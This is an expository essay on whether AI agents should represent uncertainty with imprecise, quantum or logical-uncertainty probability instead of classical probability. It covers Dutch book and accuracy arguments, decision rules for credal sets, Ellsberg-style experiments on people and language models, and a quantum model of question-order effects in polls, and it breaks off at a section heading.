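# Should AI agents represent uncertainty with non-classical probability?

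## Classical probability and three ways to depart from it

An AI agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions. It almost always has to choose without knowing everything relevant, so its designers need a way for it to represent uncertainty. The standard way is classical probability, which Andrei Kolmogorov put into axioms in 1933. The agent gives every claim one number between 0 and 1, called its credence, or degree of belief, in that claim. It revises its credences as evidence arrives and takes the action whose average result is best.

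Researchers have proposed three departures from this scheme. An agent can hold a set of probability distributions instead of just one. It can use quantum theory's rules for assigning probabilities, without the physics. Or it can assign probabilities to mathematical facts it has not worked out, such as a distant digit of pi. Whether an AI agent should do any of these is a question of both rationality and engineering.

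The case for departing from classical probability starts with three problems. First, evidence is often too weak to justify a precise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of someone whose credence is 0.75 that the mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080, when it is hard to say why it should be 0.75 rather than 0.75001. Second, the usual guarantees that a classical agent will learn assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers, but the world is too complex for any program to include it. Third, classical probability assumes that an agent has drawn every logical consequence of what it knows, which no computer has time to do. But there are also strong arguments for classical probability, and replacing it could make an agent harder for the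 people who run it to predict, understand and correct.

### The classical rules

Kolmogorov's theory begins with a single space of possibilities, exactly one of which is actual. An event is a set of possibilities. Three axioms govern the numbers:

- No event has a probability below 0.
- The whole space has probability 1.
- If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities.

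According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, Kolmogorov extended the additivity axiom to infinite sequences of mutually exclusive events and admitted that this requirement was arbitrary.

Take an agent that looks after a water pump. The pump is either faulty or sound, and an alarm either rings or stays silent, which makes four possibilities:

| | Alarm rings | Alarm silent | Total |
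|---|---|---|---|
| Pump faulty | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Pump sound | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Once the agent has the four inner numbers, the axioms determine all the others, including its credence of 0.20 in a fault. When the alarm rings, the standard way to update is conditionalization, which sets the new probability of a claim to its old probability given the evidence, where P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B). The agent drops the "silent" column and rescales the other one so that it adds up to 1. Its credence in a fault rises from 0.20 to 0.18/0.30 = 0.60.

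Given these credences, the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose shutting the pump down costs 30 whatever its condition, while leaving it on costs 100 if it is faulty and nothing if it is sound. Before the alarm, leaving it on has an expected cost of 0.20 × 100 = 20, so the agent leaves it on. After the alarm, that expected cost rises to 60, so the agent shuts it down.

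### Bets, accuracy and common sense

The oldest argument that credences should obey the axioms is about betting and goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It assumes that an agent with credence q in a claim will buy or sell, for q, a ticket that returns 1 if the claim is true. An agent with credence 0.6 in both A and not-A will therefore pay 0.60 for a ticket on each, or 1.20 in total. Exactly one ticket wins and returns 1, so the agent loses 0.20 whether or not A is true, even though it considered each purchase fair.

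A set of bets like this is a Dutch book. If the two credences added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from the agent instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct a Dutch book for a violation of each axiom. It also covers the converse, which Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955: if credences obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at the agent's own prices guarantees a loss.

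An agent that does not conditionalize can be sure to lose money on a series of bets made at different times. Suppose the pump agent has the credences in the table but is disposed to move to 0.50, not 0.60, when the alarm rings. A bookmaker who knows this sells it two tickets in advance. The first costs 0.60, which is refunded if the alarm stays silent. If the alarm rings, this ticket returns 1 if the pump is faulty and nothing otherwise. The second costs 0.03 and returns 0.10 if the alarm rings. If the alarm stays silent, the agent gets its refund on the first ticket and loses the 0.03 it paid for the second. If the alarm rings, it gains 0.07 on the second ticket but now values the first at only 0.50 and sells it back at that price, losing 0.10 on it and 0.03 overall. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a set of bets with the same structure and a sure loss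 of two cents.

Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. The agent may never meet a clever bookmaker, or may decline to bet. Alan Hájek pointed out that mismatched prices also expose the agent to sure gains if somebody takes the other side, and he repairs the argument by supposing that agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Ramsey and de Finetti thought of incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and on that reading the lost money is only a symptom of the inconsistency. Still, a program that bids or trades by itself may actually lose money, since an opponent can probe its prices thousands of times.

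The accuracy argument uses penalties for inaccuracy instead of money. Each credence's penalty is its squared distance from the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the penalties are added up. Credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A get 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever is true. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 get 0.50. So the agent could have been closer to the truth whether or not A is true, without learning anything. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for every list of credences that breaks the axioms, some list that obeys them has a lower penalty in every possible circumstance. They also proved that no list that obeys the axioms can be beaten in this way.

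Plotting the two credences as a point in a square shows why. The two possible states of the world are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the credences that obey the axioms lie on the line between them. The point (0.6, 0.6) is off that line. The nearest point on the line, (0.5, 0.5), is closer to both corners than (0.6, 0.6) is.

The theorem assumes a score that is continuous and proper, which means that an agent minimizes its expected penalty only by reporting its true credence. Plain distance is not proper. An agent with credence 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 if it reports 0.6 and 0.47 if it reports 0.65, so it has a reason to exaggerate. The argument also assumes classical logic and that the agent's credences do not affect the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a case where they do, in which a mind-reader rigs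 the outcome so that an agent is accurate only if it holds the incoherent credences 0.8 in a claim and 0.1 in its negation.

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raise a more concrete objection. In their example, an agent knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, and has credence 0.7 in heads but 0.6 in tails. Every pair of credences that is certain to beat this one on the squared score changes the credence in heads from 0.7, the only number the agent had evidence for. The obvious correction, 0.7 and 0.3, is not certain to beat the original pair because it scores worse if the coin lands tails. So the theorem shows that something is wrong with the agent's credences, but it doesn't always show how to correct them.

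Cox's theorem, which the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946, starts from assumptions about plausibility rather than from bets or scores. Cox assumed that the plausibility of a claim, given some information, is a real number. He also assumed that the plausibility of not-A depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A. He concluded that any such system can be rescaled to probability.

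Halpern explains in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* that this informal version of the theorem is false. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade found a counterexample with finitely many possibilities, in which the plausibility of a conjunction is the smaller of the plausibilities of its two parts. Jeff Paris's proof, which Halpern accepts as rigorous, adds a density requirement, which is roughly that the plausibilities come arbitrarily close to every value between 0 and 1. This requires infinitely many possibilities, but many domains in AI are finite. One could enlarge a finite domain by adding coin tosses, but the agent would then have to assign plausibilities to those irrelevant events. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) proves a uniqueness theorem with a similar conclusion, without requiring density or assuming that the agent can compare every pair of plausibilities. Cox's project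 is therefore more defensible than Halpern's criticism alone suggests.

### What each departure gives up

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that represents one agent's beliefs, in place of a single distribution. The set is usually convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member, and closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary. The agent's credence in a claim is then imprecise, often a range such as 0.2 to 0.7. This drops the Dutch book argument's assumption that the agent buys and sells at the same price. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) uses credal sets to work out which requirements on AI providers a regulator can enforce. It explains that the agent has an upper limit on what it will pay and a lower limit on what it will sell for, instead of one fair price. With a range of 0.2 to 0.7, the agent buys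 a ticket below 0.20, sells one above 0.70, and may do neither in between.

Such ranges can arise from ordinary single-number probabilities. If an agent has credence 0.6 that one pump will fail and 0.7 that another will, and knows nothing about how the failures are related, then the probability that both fail can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. Choosing a single number would mean guessing at that relationship.

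Another motive is to represent how much evidence an agent has. An agent may have credence 0.5 in heads both for a coin it has seen land heads in 50 of 100 tosses and for a coin it has never seen. A credal set can represent the difference with a range near 0.5 for the first coin and a range from 0 to 1 for the second. A classical agent can also represent it, through how much its credence would change after another toss. If it starts by treating every bias as equally likely, seeing one head moves its credence from 0.5 to 0.67 for the second coin, but only to about 0.505 for the first. However, it must still value a single bet on either coin the same.

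An agent updates a credal set by conditionalizing every distribution in it, which has some odd results. If the range for a hypothesis is the whole of 0 to 1, evidence short of proof leaves it there, so an agent that starts from total ignorance never learns from such evidence. Learning can also widen a range, an effect called dilation. Suppose the agent knows nothing about a claim. Someone who knows whether it is true writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, with the true one on heads, and hides which side is heads. Before the toss, the agent's credence in heads is exactly 0.5. The coin then lands with the claim facing up. The agent now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so its credence in heads spreads to the whole range from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the denial had come up. Accuracy is also harder to measure with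 credal sets. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed in 2012 that no strictly proper score can rate imprecise credences with a single number.

Quantum probability drops the assumption that all events can be combined in a single space. It represents events as subspaces of a vector space, such as lines through the origin of a plane, instead of as sets of possibilities. Vanderbilt University's *Quantum Cognition* lists the classical rules that fail as a result. In a simple example, the agent's state is an arrow of length 1, and the probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto the line for that answer. After the agent answers, the arrow lies along that line. Suppose the line for a yes to A lies along the initial arrow, and the line for a yes to B is at 45 degrees to it. If asked about A alone, the agent says yes with probability 1. If asked about B first, it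 says yes or no with probability 0.5 each, and either answer lowers the probability of a yes to A to 0.5.

So the probability of A is 1, but the probabilities of the two routes to A through B add up to 0.5. In classical probability, these two figures would be equal. Here, A and B are incompatible questions. They have no joint distribution, and the order in which they are asked matters. Cox's argument does not apply here because his derivation of the sum rule relies on classical laws of logic, as *Natural information measures in Cox' approach for contextual probabilistic theories* (2015) makes explicit.

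Theories of logical uncertainty drop the assumption that an agent knows all logical consequences. The classical axioms give every logical truth probability 1, and some versions extend this to every necessary truth. Under those versions, an agent must have credence 1 or 0 that a particular far-off digit of pi is 7. A credence of 0.1 seems sensible for an agent that has not computed the digit, but it exposes the agent to a sure loss against someone who has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch books acknowledges this problem and adds that no procedure can decide in general whether a sentence is a logical truth. Since no computer can do what the axiom requires, researchers studying logical uncertainty look for a weaker kind of coherence over logical sentences.

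Credal sets and logical uncertainty are both built from classical parts. Every member of a credal set is an ordinary distribution, and an agent whose set has one member is a classical agent. An agent with logical uncertainty also uses ordinary probabilities, but its list of possibilities includes some that a perfect reasoner would rule out. Quantum probability departs further from classical probability because it changes how events combine, and the two theories agree only where all the questions are compatible.

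### Choosing with a credal set

A classical agent with expected utilities in hand knows what to do. An agent with a credal set has a range of expected values for each option and needs a further rule. The bottom of the range is the option's lower expectation, the smallest expected value that any distribution in the set gives it, and the top is its upper expectation. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the main rules:

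- Maximin picks the option with the highest lower expectation.
- E-admissibility permits an option if at least one distribution in the set makes it the best of all.
- Maximality permits an option unless some single rival has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

Suppose the pump agent's credence in a fault runs from 0.3 to 0.7. It can overhaul the pump, which is worth 10 if the pump is faulty and nothing otherwise, or run it at half speed, which is worth 4 either way. The overhaul has a lower expectation of 3 and an upper expectation of 7. Maximin picks half speed, because 4 is more than 3. E-admissibility and maximality permit both options, because the overhaul is better when the probability of a fault is above 0.4 and half speed is better when it is below. These two rules always agree when there are only two options, as Troffaes notes, so a third is needed to show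 how they differ. Suppose the agent can also keep the pump at full speed, which is worth 10 if the pump is sound and nothing if it is faulty.

| Option | If faulty | If sound | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Permitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhaul | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 | E-admissibility, maximality |
| Full speed | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 | E-admissibility, maximality |
| Half speed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | maximin, maximality |

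Maximin still picks half speed. E-admissibility now forbids it because, whatever the probability of a fault, either the overhaul or full speed has an expected value of at least 5. Maximality permits all three options, since neither other option beats half speed under every distribution.

An argument Troffaes makes against maximality applies here. The agent could toss a fair coin to choose between the overhaul and full speed. The toss has an expected value of 5 under every distribution in the set, so it is hard to see why half speed should remain acceptable. An agent using maximin would also switch to the coin toss if it were available, which suggests that maximin's cautious choice in the table depends on how few options are listed.

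All three rules reduce to expected utility when the credal set has one member; *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) stresses this for E-admissibility and maximality, which otherwise differ fundamentally. Maximin usually gives a definite answer, but it can be far too cautious. A maximin agent with no idea whether the number of stars is even or odd would take 2 pounds for certain over a gamble that pays 1 pound if the number is even and a million if it is odd. E-admissibility and maximality narrow the choice as the credal set shrinks, but they often leave several options, so the agent needs another way to choose among them.

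### What a designer needs to find out

For any of these departures, a designer should first ask whether a classical agent could do the same job, perhaps with a richer space of possibilities. If it could not, or could do so only clumsily, the designer should ask five more questions.

- Does the agent take sure losses? The Dutch book argument is a warning to anyone who leaves the axioms, though quantum probability has a Dutch book defence of its own. Refusing bets can be costly too: Adam Elga's example is a pair of bets that an agent with imprecise credences may turn down one after the other, although together they guarantee a profit.
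- Does it accept human correction? An agent's uncertainty about what people want can affect whether it lets them overrule it or switch it off, so the form of that uncertainty may matter.
- Can people read its beliefs? A range shows at a glance that evidence is thin, but a credal set over many variables contains much more than its ranges, and an arrow in a vector space has no everyday reading.
- Can a computer run it? With n options, Troffaes counts n linear programs (a standard kind of optimization problem) for E-admissibility and n² − n for maximality, each of which grows with the number of possibilities.
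- How much performance does it give up? The usual measure is regret, the reward an agent misses compared with the best policy for the true environment. A cautious agent may pay for its caution in every environment that turns out to be harmless, while a classical agent may pay more in an environment that its hypotheses left out.

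## Ellsberg's urns and the human dislike of unknown odds

The best-known evidence that people do not always act on a single probability comes from a thought experiment that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball. A person first chooses between a ticket that returns 1 if the ball is red and one that returns 1 if it is black. The second choice is between a ticket that returns 1 if the ball is red or yellow and one that returns 1 if it is black or yellow.

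Many people take the ticket for red in the first choice and the ticket for "black or yellow" in the second. Both tickets have known odds, and economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

No single probability distribution fits both preferences. Let r, b and y be the person's credences in red, black and yellow. All the tickets pay the same prize, so someone who maximizes expected utility wants the best chance of winning it. Preferring red to black therefore means r > b. Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow means b + y > r + y, so b > r.

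Maximin does fit. Take the credal set in which red has probability 1/3, black has any probability from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has the rest:

| Ticket | Chance of winning | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Maximin picks red over black, because the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 with red and 0 with black. It then picks the bet on black or yellow over the bet on red or yellow, because the lowest chance is 2/3 with the first and 1/3 with the second. E-admissibility and maximality permit these choices but also permit the opposite ones, since black is the better bet if the urn holds more than 30 black balls.

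The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the philosopher Katie Steele's qualification that the explanation works only if the person's belief really is a range. An exact credence would rule out having both preferences even if the person could not identify it by introspection.

### How common the pattern is

Researchers have run versions of Ellsberg's choices in hundreds of experiments and have usually found ambiguity aversion. But most of these experiments gave people a fairly good chance of winning something, and Ellsberg suggested in 2011 that this focus was too narrow.

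*Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) tested other conditions on more than 500 people. Each participant picked a personal colour before hearing what the experiment was about. An opaque bag already held 100 coloured chips, in proportions that neither the participants nor the experimenters knew. In the two-colour version, participants chose between betting on their own colour from this bag and betting on a second bag with 50 winning chips. In the ten-colour version, the second bag had 10 winning chips. Some participants stood to gain €20, some to lose €20, and some to gain or lose €10.

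Kocher and colleagues found the usual aversion to the unknown bag when people had an even chance of gaining €20. With losses or lower probabilities, people were neutral or even preferred the unknown bag. These results fit poorly with maximin as a description of people, because maximin predicts aversion in all these conditions. If any mixture of colours is possible, the worst case for a bet on a colour is that the bag has no chips of that colour, and the worst case for a threatened loss is that every chip triggers it.

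Camerer and Weber (1992), in *Recent Developments in Modeling Preferences*, report much evidence that people prefer to bet on events they know more about, even when they think the alternatives are equally likely. Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Ambiguity aversion and the degree of ambiguity*, found that seeing a sample reduces ambiguity aversion. Many of their participants liked a little ambiguity but disliked a lot of it.

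People also differ greatly in how they treat unknown odds. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided money among three assets at changing prices. Each asset paid out in one of three states. As in the urn, one state had a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion. A maximin-type model better explained the choices of 42.9% of the participants, while a model that gave each state a probability of 1/3 better explained those of 44.8%.

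The maximin-type model values each option at a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected values, with weight α on the lowest, so α = 1 is full maximin. In this experiment, α = 1/2 is equivalent to ordinary expected utility, and the best-fitting values were just above 1/2. The average participant was therefore only mildly averse to ambiguity.

Experiments can also hide some of the aversion, because many pay out on only one decision, selected at random. Suppose a coin toss selects which of Ellsberg's two choices counts. Someone who picks black and then red or yellow wins with probability ½b + ½(1 − b) = ½, whatever the share b of black balls. Picking red and then black or yellow also gives ½. A person who considers both choices together therefore faces no ambiguity and has no reason to avoid black. The results of *Randomize at your own Risk* suggest that about half of ambiguity-averse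 subjects combine their choices this way, so simple counts of ambiguity-averse people may be too low.

### Rival explanations

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maximin over a set of probabilities as a model of such choices. Its main rival, the smooth model, uses second-order probabilities, or probabilities of probabilities. A person assigns a credence to each possible composition of the urn and works out the chance of winning under each. They then put each chance through a curve that flattens as the chance rises, and average the results.

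Suppose a person thinks that the 60 balls are either all black or all yellow, with credence 1/2 in each, and that the curve is the square root. A ticket on black wins with probability 2/3 or 0, so its value is ½ × √(2/3) = 0.41. A ticket on red is worth √(1/3) = 0.58. In the second choice, a ticket on black or yellow is worth √(2/3) = 0.82. A ticket on red or yellow wins with probability 1/3 or 1, so it is worth ½ × (0.58 + 1) = 0.79. The person therefore makes both of Ellsberg's choices. Without the curve, black would be worth 1/3, the same as red.

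The smooth model matters for the design of agents because it keeps beliefs classical and changes only the rule for choosing. Ellsberg's choices are consistent with this model, so they do not show that a person's beliefs are a set of probabilities.

The maximin-type model predicts that people will split their money exactly evenly between the two unknown states over a whole range of prices, because an even split removes the ambiguity. The smooth model predicts an even split only at isolated prices. But Dembo and colleagues could not test the smooth model directly, because its measure of ambiguity aversion is hard to separate from the scale of a person's utilities.

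*Is it All Connected?* reports that people who avoid ambiguity also tend to avoid compound lotteries, in which one draw with known odds determines the odds of another. A computer might, for example, choose the number of black balls from 0 to 60, with every number equally likely. The chance of black is then exactly 1/3, so the bet is not ambiguous. The link supports models with second-order probabilities, but it would also appear if people found it hard to combine the probabilities from two stages.

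Another explanation is suspicion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people apply a habit from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet probably has an advantage. Chen points out in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* that in a typical experiment somebody else knows what is in the urn. When he removed that difference in information but kept the ambiguity, subjects preferred the ambiguous bet. However, Kocher and colleagues still found ambiguity aversion for even chances of a gain when participants chose their own colour and the experimenters didn't know the mixture either. Suspicion may therefore explain some of the pattern, but probably not all of it.

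The hardest result for all these models to explain involves bets in which ambiguity can only help. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn of red and black balls, puts it back, draws again, and pays out if the colours match. If the share of red is p, the chance of a match is p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.50 when p is 0.5 and 0.58 when p is 0.7, and it never falls below 0.50. *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2023) reports that, in an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 708 Americans, 55% preferred a bet with known odds to an ambiguous bet that always had a higher chance of winning. The experiment's design indicates that misunderstanding was not the main reason. Maximin cannot explain this preference, because a bet that is better under every distribution also has the better worst case.

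*Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), a survey of the experimental work, describes the evidence on both psychological mechanisms and the link to behaviour outside the laboratory as mixed.

### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

Defenders of ambiguity aversion can point out that nothing about the urn favours 20 black balls over 40. The philosopher Mark Kaplan argues that an agent who settles on an exact probability anyway is "not giving evidence its due". Defenders of classical probability can reply that nothing favours black over yellow either, so each should get a probability of 1/3, which makes red and black equally good bets. A classical agent may still choose red but won't pay extra for it, so the two sides disagree about whether known odds are worth paying for.

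The classical objection to paying is the sure-thing principle, part of Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility. Under this principle, an event in which two options give the same result should not affect the choice between them. If the ball is yellow, the tickets on red and on black both return nothing, and the two tickets in the second choice both return 1. Ignoring yellow makes the two choices identical, so a person who takes the red ticket in the first should take the red-or-yellow ticket in the second. A defender of Ellsberg's choices can answer that yellow does matter, because adding it to black makes a bet on exactly 60 balls.

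Paying for known odds can also waste money. Suppose an agent holds one ticket on black and another on red or yellow. It pays 0.05 to exchange the first for red and 0.05 to exchange the second for black or yellow. Exactly one of its tickets will win whether or not it makes the exchanges, so it spends 0.10 for nothing. A maximin agent can avoid this loss by evaluating all its bets together, which requires keeping track of them. It starts with a certain return of 1, and the first exchange would lower its worst-case expected return to 2/3, so it refuses.

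Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists consider absurd, such as sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs and aversion to information. In the urn example, an agent prefers betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow, so it holds tickets on black and yellow. It then learns that the ball is not yellow and can swap its black ticket for a red one. After updating, the probability of red is between 1/3 and 1 and that of black is between 0 and 2/3, so maximin favours the swap, contrary to the agent's original preference. If the agent keeps black to stick to its plan, its choice depends on a yellow ticket that is now worthless, since an agent that never had one would take red. If it swaps, it abandons its plan, and an agent that foresees this may prefer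 not to learn whether the ball is yellow.

One could reply that keeping black just carries out the policy that had the best guarantee at the start. That seems reasonable for an agent that can commit itself to a policy, but its present choices then depend on its history, which an observer may not know.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that the "beliefs" in these models are not beliefs in any ordinary sense. This is a real difficulty, because choices alone may not separate a person's beliefs from their attitude to uncertainty. For example, someone who thinks the probability of black is anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and who uses the weighted rule with α = 0.6, values the black ticket at 0.27 and the red-or-yellow ticket at 0.60. A strict maximin agent whose range for black is 0.27 to 0.40 assigns the same two values.

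In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) credit the founders of the ambiguity models with exposing important weaknesses in economics. They accept that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how an agent should form one. Coherence rules out Ellsberg's pair of preferences but does not determine whether the credence in black should be 1/3 or 1/10.

Trpin (2014) argues in *Why Credences Cannot Be Imprecise* that anyone who prefers the known colour must believe that there are fewer than 30 balls of the rival colour, which makes their second choice inconsistent. He also argues that imprecise credences give no rational guidance between the tickets. The first argument assumes that people choose by expected utility, which is the point in dispute. The second is correct about imprecise credences on their own. A rule such as maximin supplies the missing guidance,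 but that rule then needs its own defence.

Human behaviour is a poor argument for giving AI agents non-classical probability. People are cautious about ambiguity when they have an even chance of a gain, but neutral towards it or drawn to it when they face losses. If their caution were a reason for agents to be cautious, their response to losses would be a reason for agents to drop that caution. In the American sample, 55% turned down a higher chance of winning, and few designers would want an agent that did the same. The argument from thin evidence is stronger, and it doesn't depend on whether people make Ellsberg's choices.

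### Acting for someone who dislikes unknown odds

An AI agent that invests or chooses a treatment for someone else may have a client who dislikes unknown odds, whether or not this is rational. The agent can keep a single probability distribution and treat the client's dislike as a preference, as in the smooth model, without having imprecise beliefs itself. A human adviser does much the same with a client's dislike of risk.

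But the agent would have to learn how strong the preference is. A single probability better described nearly half of Dembo and colleagues' participants. Building in maximin would misrepresent these people, and it would probably be too cautious for most of the others. Kocher and colleagues similarly warn governments that a policy may harm the people it is meant to help if it assumes the wrong attitude to ambiguity. If a client is about to reject a bet that is better under every possible distribution, the agent should at least explain this first.

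### Ellsberg's choices put to language models

Language models also give ambiguity-averse answers. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B sixteen questions from psychology, repeating each question 100 times per model. The ambiguity question came from Ellsberg's two-urn experiment, in which one urn has equal numbers of red and black balls and the other has an unknown mixture. All four models gave the typical human answer every time, which did not happen on any of the other five questions about preferences. On the ten questions about beliefs, three of the four models mostly answered correctly.

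Bini and colleagues conjecture that the models' human-like preferences come partly from training on human feedback. The models may also have learned the usual answer from the many texts that discuss Ellsberg. Telling the models to answer as a rational investor using expected utility raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by only 4.3 percentage points across all twelve models in the study.

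*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families. In a typical question, one urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, the other held 50 balls in an unspecified ratio, and drawing a red ball won $30. The questions varied in the prize and the order of the options. Most models chose the urn with the known ratio almost every time, far more often than people typically do. One version of Olmo3 seemed neutral, but its answers largely followed the order of the options.

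These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because only red won and the model had to choose one urn. A classical agent with credence 0.5 in red for both urns could break the tie by choosing the known urn every time. A better test would start with a low known chance of winning and raise it step by step until the model switched to the known urn, as Kocher and colleagues did with people. Not every study with Ellsberg-style urns measures ambiguity aversion. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) used them with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to estimate how closely choices follow expected utility, and he states that his model has the wrong form for testing ambiguity aversion.

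The results still contrast with how models handle known odds. In Tak and colleagues' experiments, models that reasoned before answering mostly chose the option with the higher expected value when the question stated the probabilities. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compared 20 models on risky choices, also found that reasoning models tend to behave rationally. The attitude to ambiguity was also easy to shift. When Tak and colleagues altered the internal activity of two models to induce "sadness", those models chose the known urn less often.

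The models in these experiments are several generations old, and newer ones may answer differently. But an assistant built on a model that prefers known odds could steer every client towards them, including clients who do not care about ambiguity. Instructing the models to use expected utility had little effect, so designers would need to measure the assistant's own switching point before trusting it to follow a client's.

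## Question order in opinion polls

People's answers to a question can depend on the question before it, and some psychologists think quantum probability explains how. Their standard example is a Gallup poll of 1,002 Americans from September 1997. Gallup asked half of them whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then whether Al Gore was. The other half heard the same questions in the opposite order. The table shows how many said yes.

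| | Question came first | Question came second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Gore led by 18 points in answers to the first question asked, but by only 3 points in answers to the second. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) uses this poll to introduce its quantum model of order effects.

An order effect is compatible with classical probability. In classical probability, "A and B" is the same event as "B and A", so its probability cannot depend on the order. But the two halves of Gallup's sample were asked the questions in different orders, and a classical model can include the order in its space of possibilities and give each order its own probabilities. Wang and Busemeyer object that this only redescribes the results. Such a model could fit any pair of results, so unlike their own model, it predicts nothing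 about how the results for the two orders are related.

### States and projectors

The model uses the usual quantum rules. A person's state is an arrow of length 1, and each answer corresponds to a subspace. The space may have any number of dimensions, so this subspace can be a line, a plane or something larger. The subspaces for yes and no are at right angles and together span the whole space. The projector for a subspace takes any arrow to the nearest point in that subspace, called the arrow's projection. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the state's projection onto the subspace for that answer. After the person answers, the new state is the projection onto the subspace for the answer given, stretched back to length 1.

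Wang and Busemeyer illustrate the model in a plane. The line for a yes to Clinton is at 45 degrees to the line for a yes to Gore. The person's state lies between them, about 33 degrees from the Clinton line and 12 degrees from the Gore line. The probability of a yes is therefore 0.70 for Clinton and 0.96 for Gore when each question comes first. Once the person has answered about Clinton, the state lies on the line for yes or the line for no to Clinton. Both are at 45 degrees to the Gore lines, so the probability of a yes to Gore is 0.50. In the other order, the probability of a yes to Clinton is also 0.50, so Gore has no lead when each question comes second. The example exaggerates the Gallup result, but it shows how answering one question can change the answer to the next.

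The probability of a sequence of answers is the squared length of the arrow that results from applying each answer's projector in turn to the state s. Let P be the projector for a yes to question A and Q the projector for a yes to question B. The projectors for no are I − P and I − Q, where I leaves every arrow unchanged. The probability of a yes to A followed by a no to B is then the squared length of (I − Q)Ps. If PQ = QP, the questions are compatible and their order does not affect the probabilities.

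### The QQ equality

Although the model allows order effects, it puts a strict limit on them. Applying a projector twice has the same effect as applying it once, so PP = P. Projectors are also symmetric, in the sense that the squared length of (I − Q)Ps equals the inner product of s with P(I − Q)Ps. Each sequence of answers therefore has an operator that determines its probability. When A comes first, the operators for the two ways of giving different answers are:

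- Yes to A, then no to B: P(I − Q)P = P − PQP
- No to A, then yes to B: (I − P)Q(I − P) = Q − PQ − QP + PQP

The PQP terms cancel, and the sum is P + Q − PQ − QP. Asking B first swaps P and Q, which leaves this sum unchanged. So the probability that the two answers disagree is the same in both orders, which is called the quantum question (QQ) equality. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) notes an equivalent form, that the two answers agree equally often in both orders.

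The prediction has no free parameters that a researcher could adjust to fit the data, because the proof works for any state, any pair of projectors and any number of dimensions. The equality also holds when averaged over people with different beliefs. Kang (2026) proves in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* that a mixture satisfies it if each component does and the proportions are the same in both orders. Random assignment makes the proportions roughly the same across the two orders.

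Wang and Busemeyer give the following results for the Gallup respondents who answered yes or no to both questions:

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.4899 | 0.5625 |
| Yes to Clinton only | 0.0447 | 0.0255 |
| Yes to Gore only | 0.1767 | 0.1991 |
| No to both | 0.2886 | 0.2130 |
| Total who gave different answers | 0.2214 | 0.2246 |

Asking about Gore first raised the share who trusted both men by about 7 points and lowered the share who trusted neither by almost the same amount. The disagreement rates, 0.221 and 0.225, barely differ, but such a close match was partly luck. With about 440 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is nearly 0.03, so this poll could have missed a true difference of several points, and a convincing test needs many polls.

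### The survey evidence

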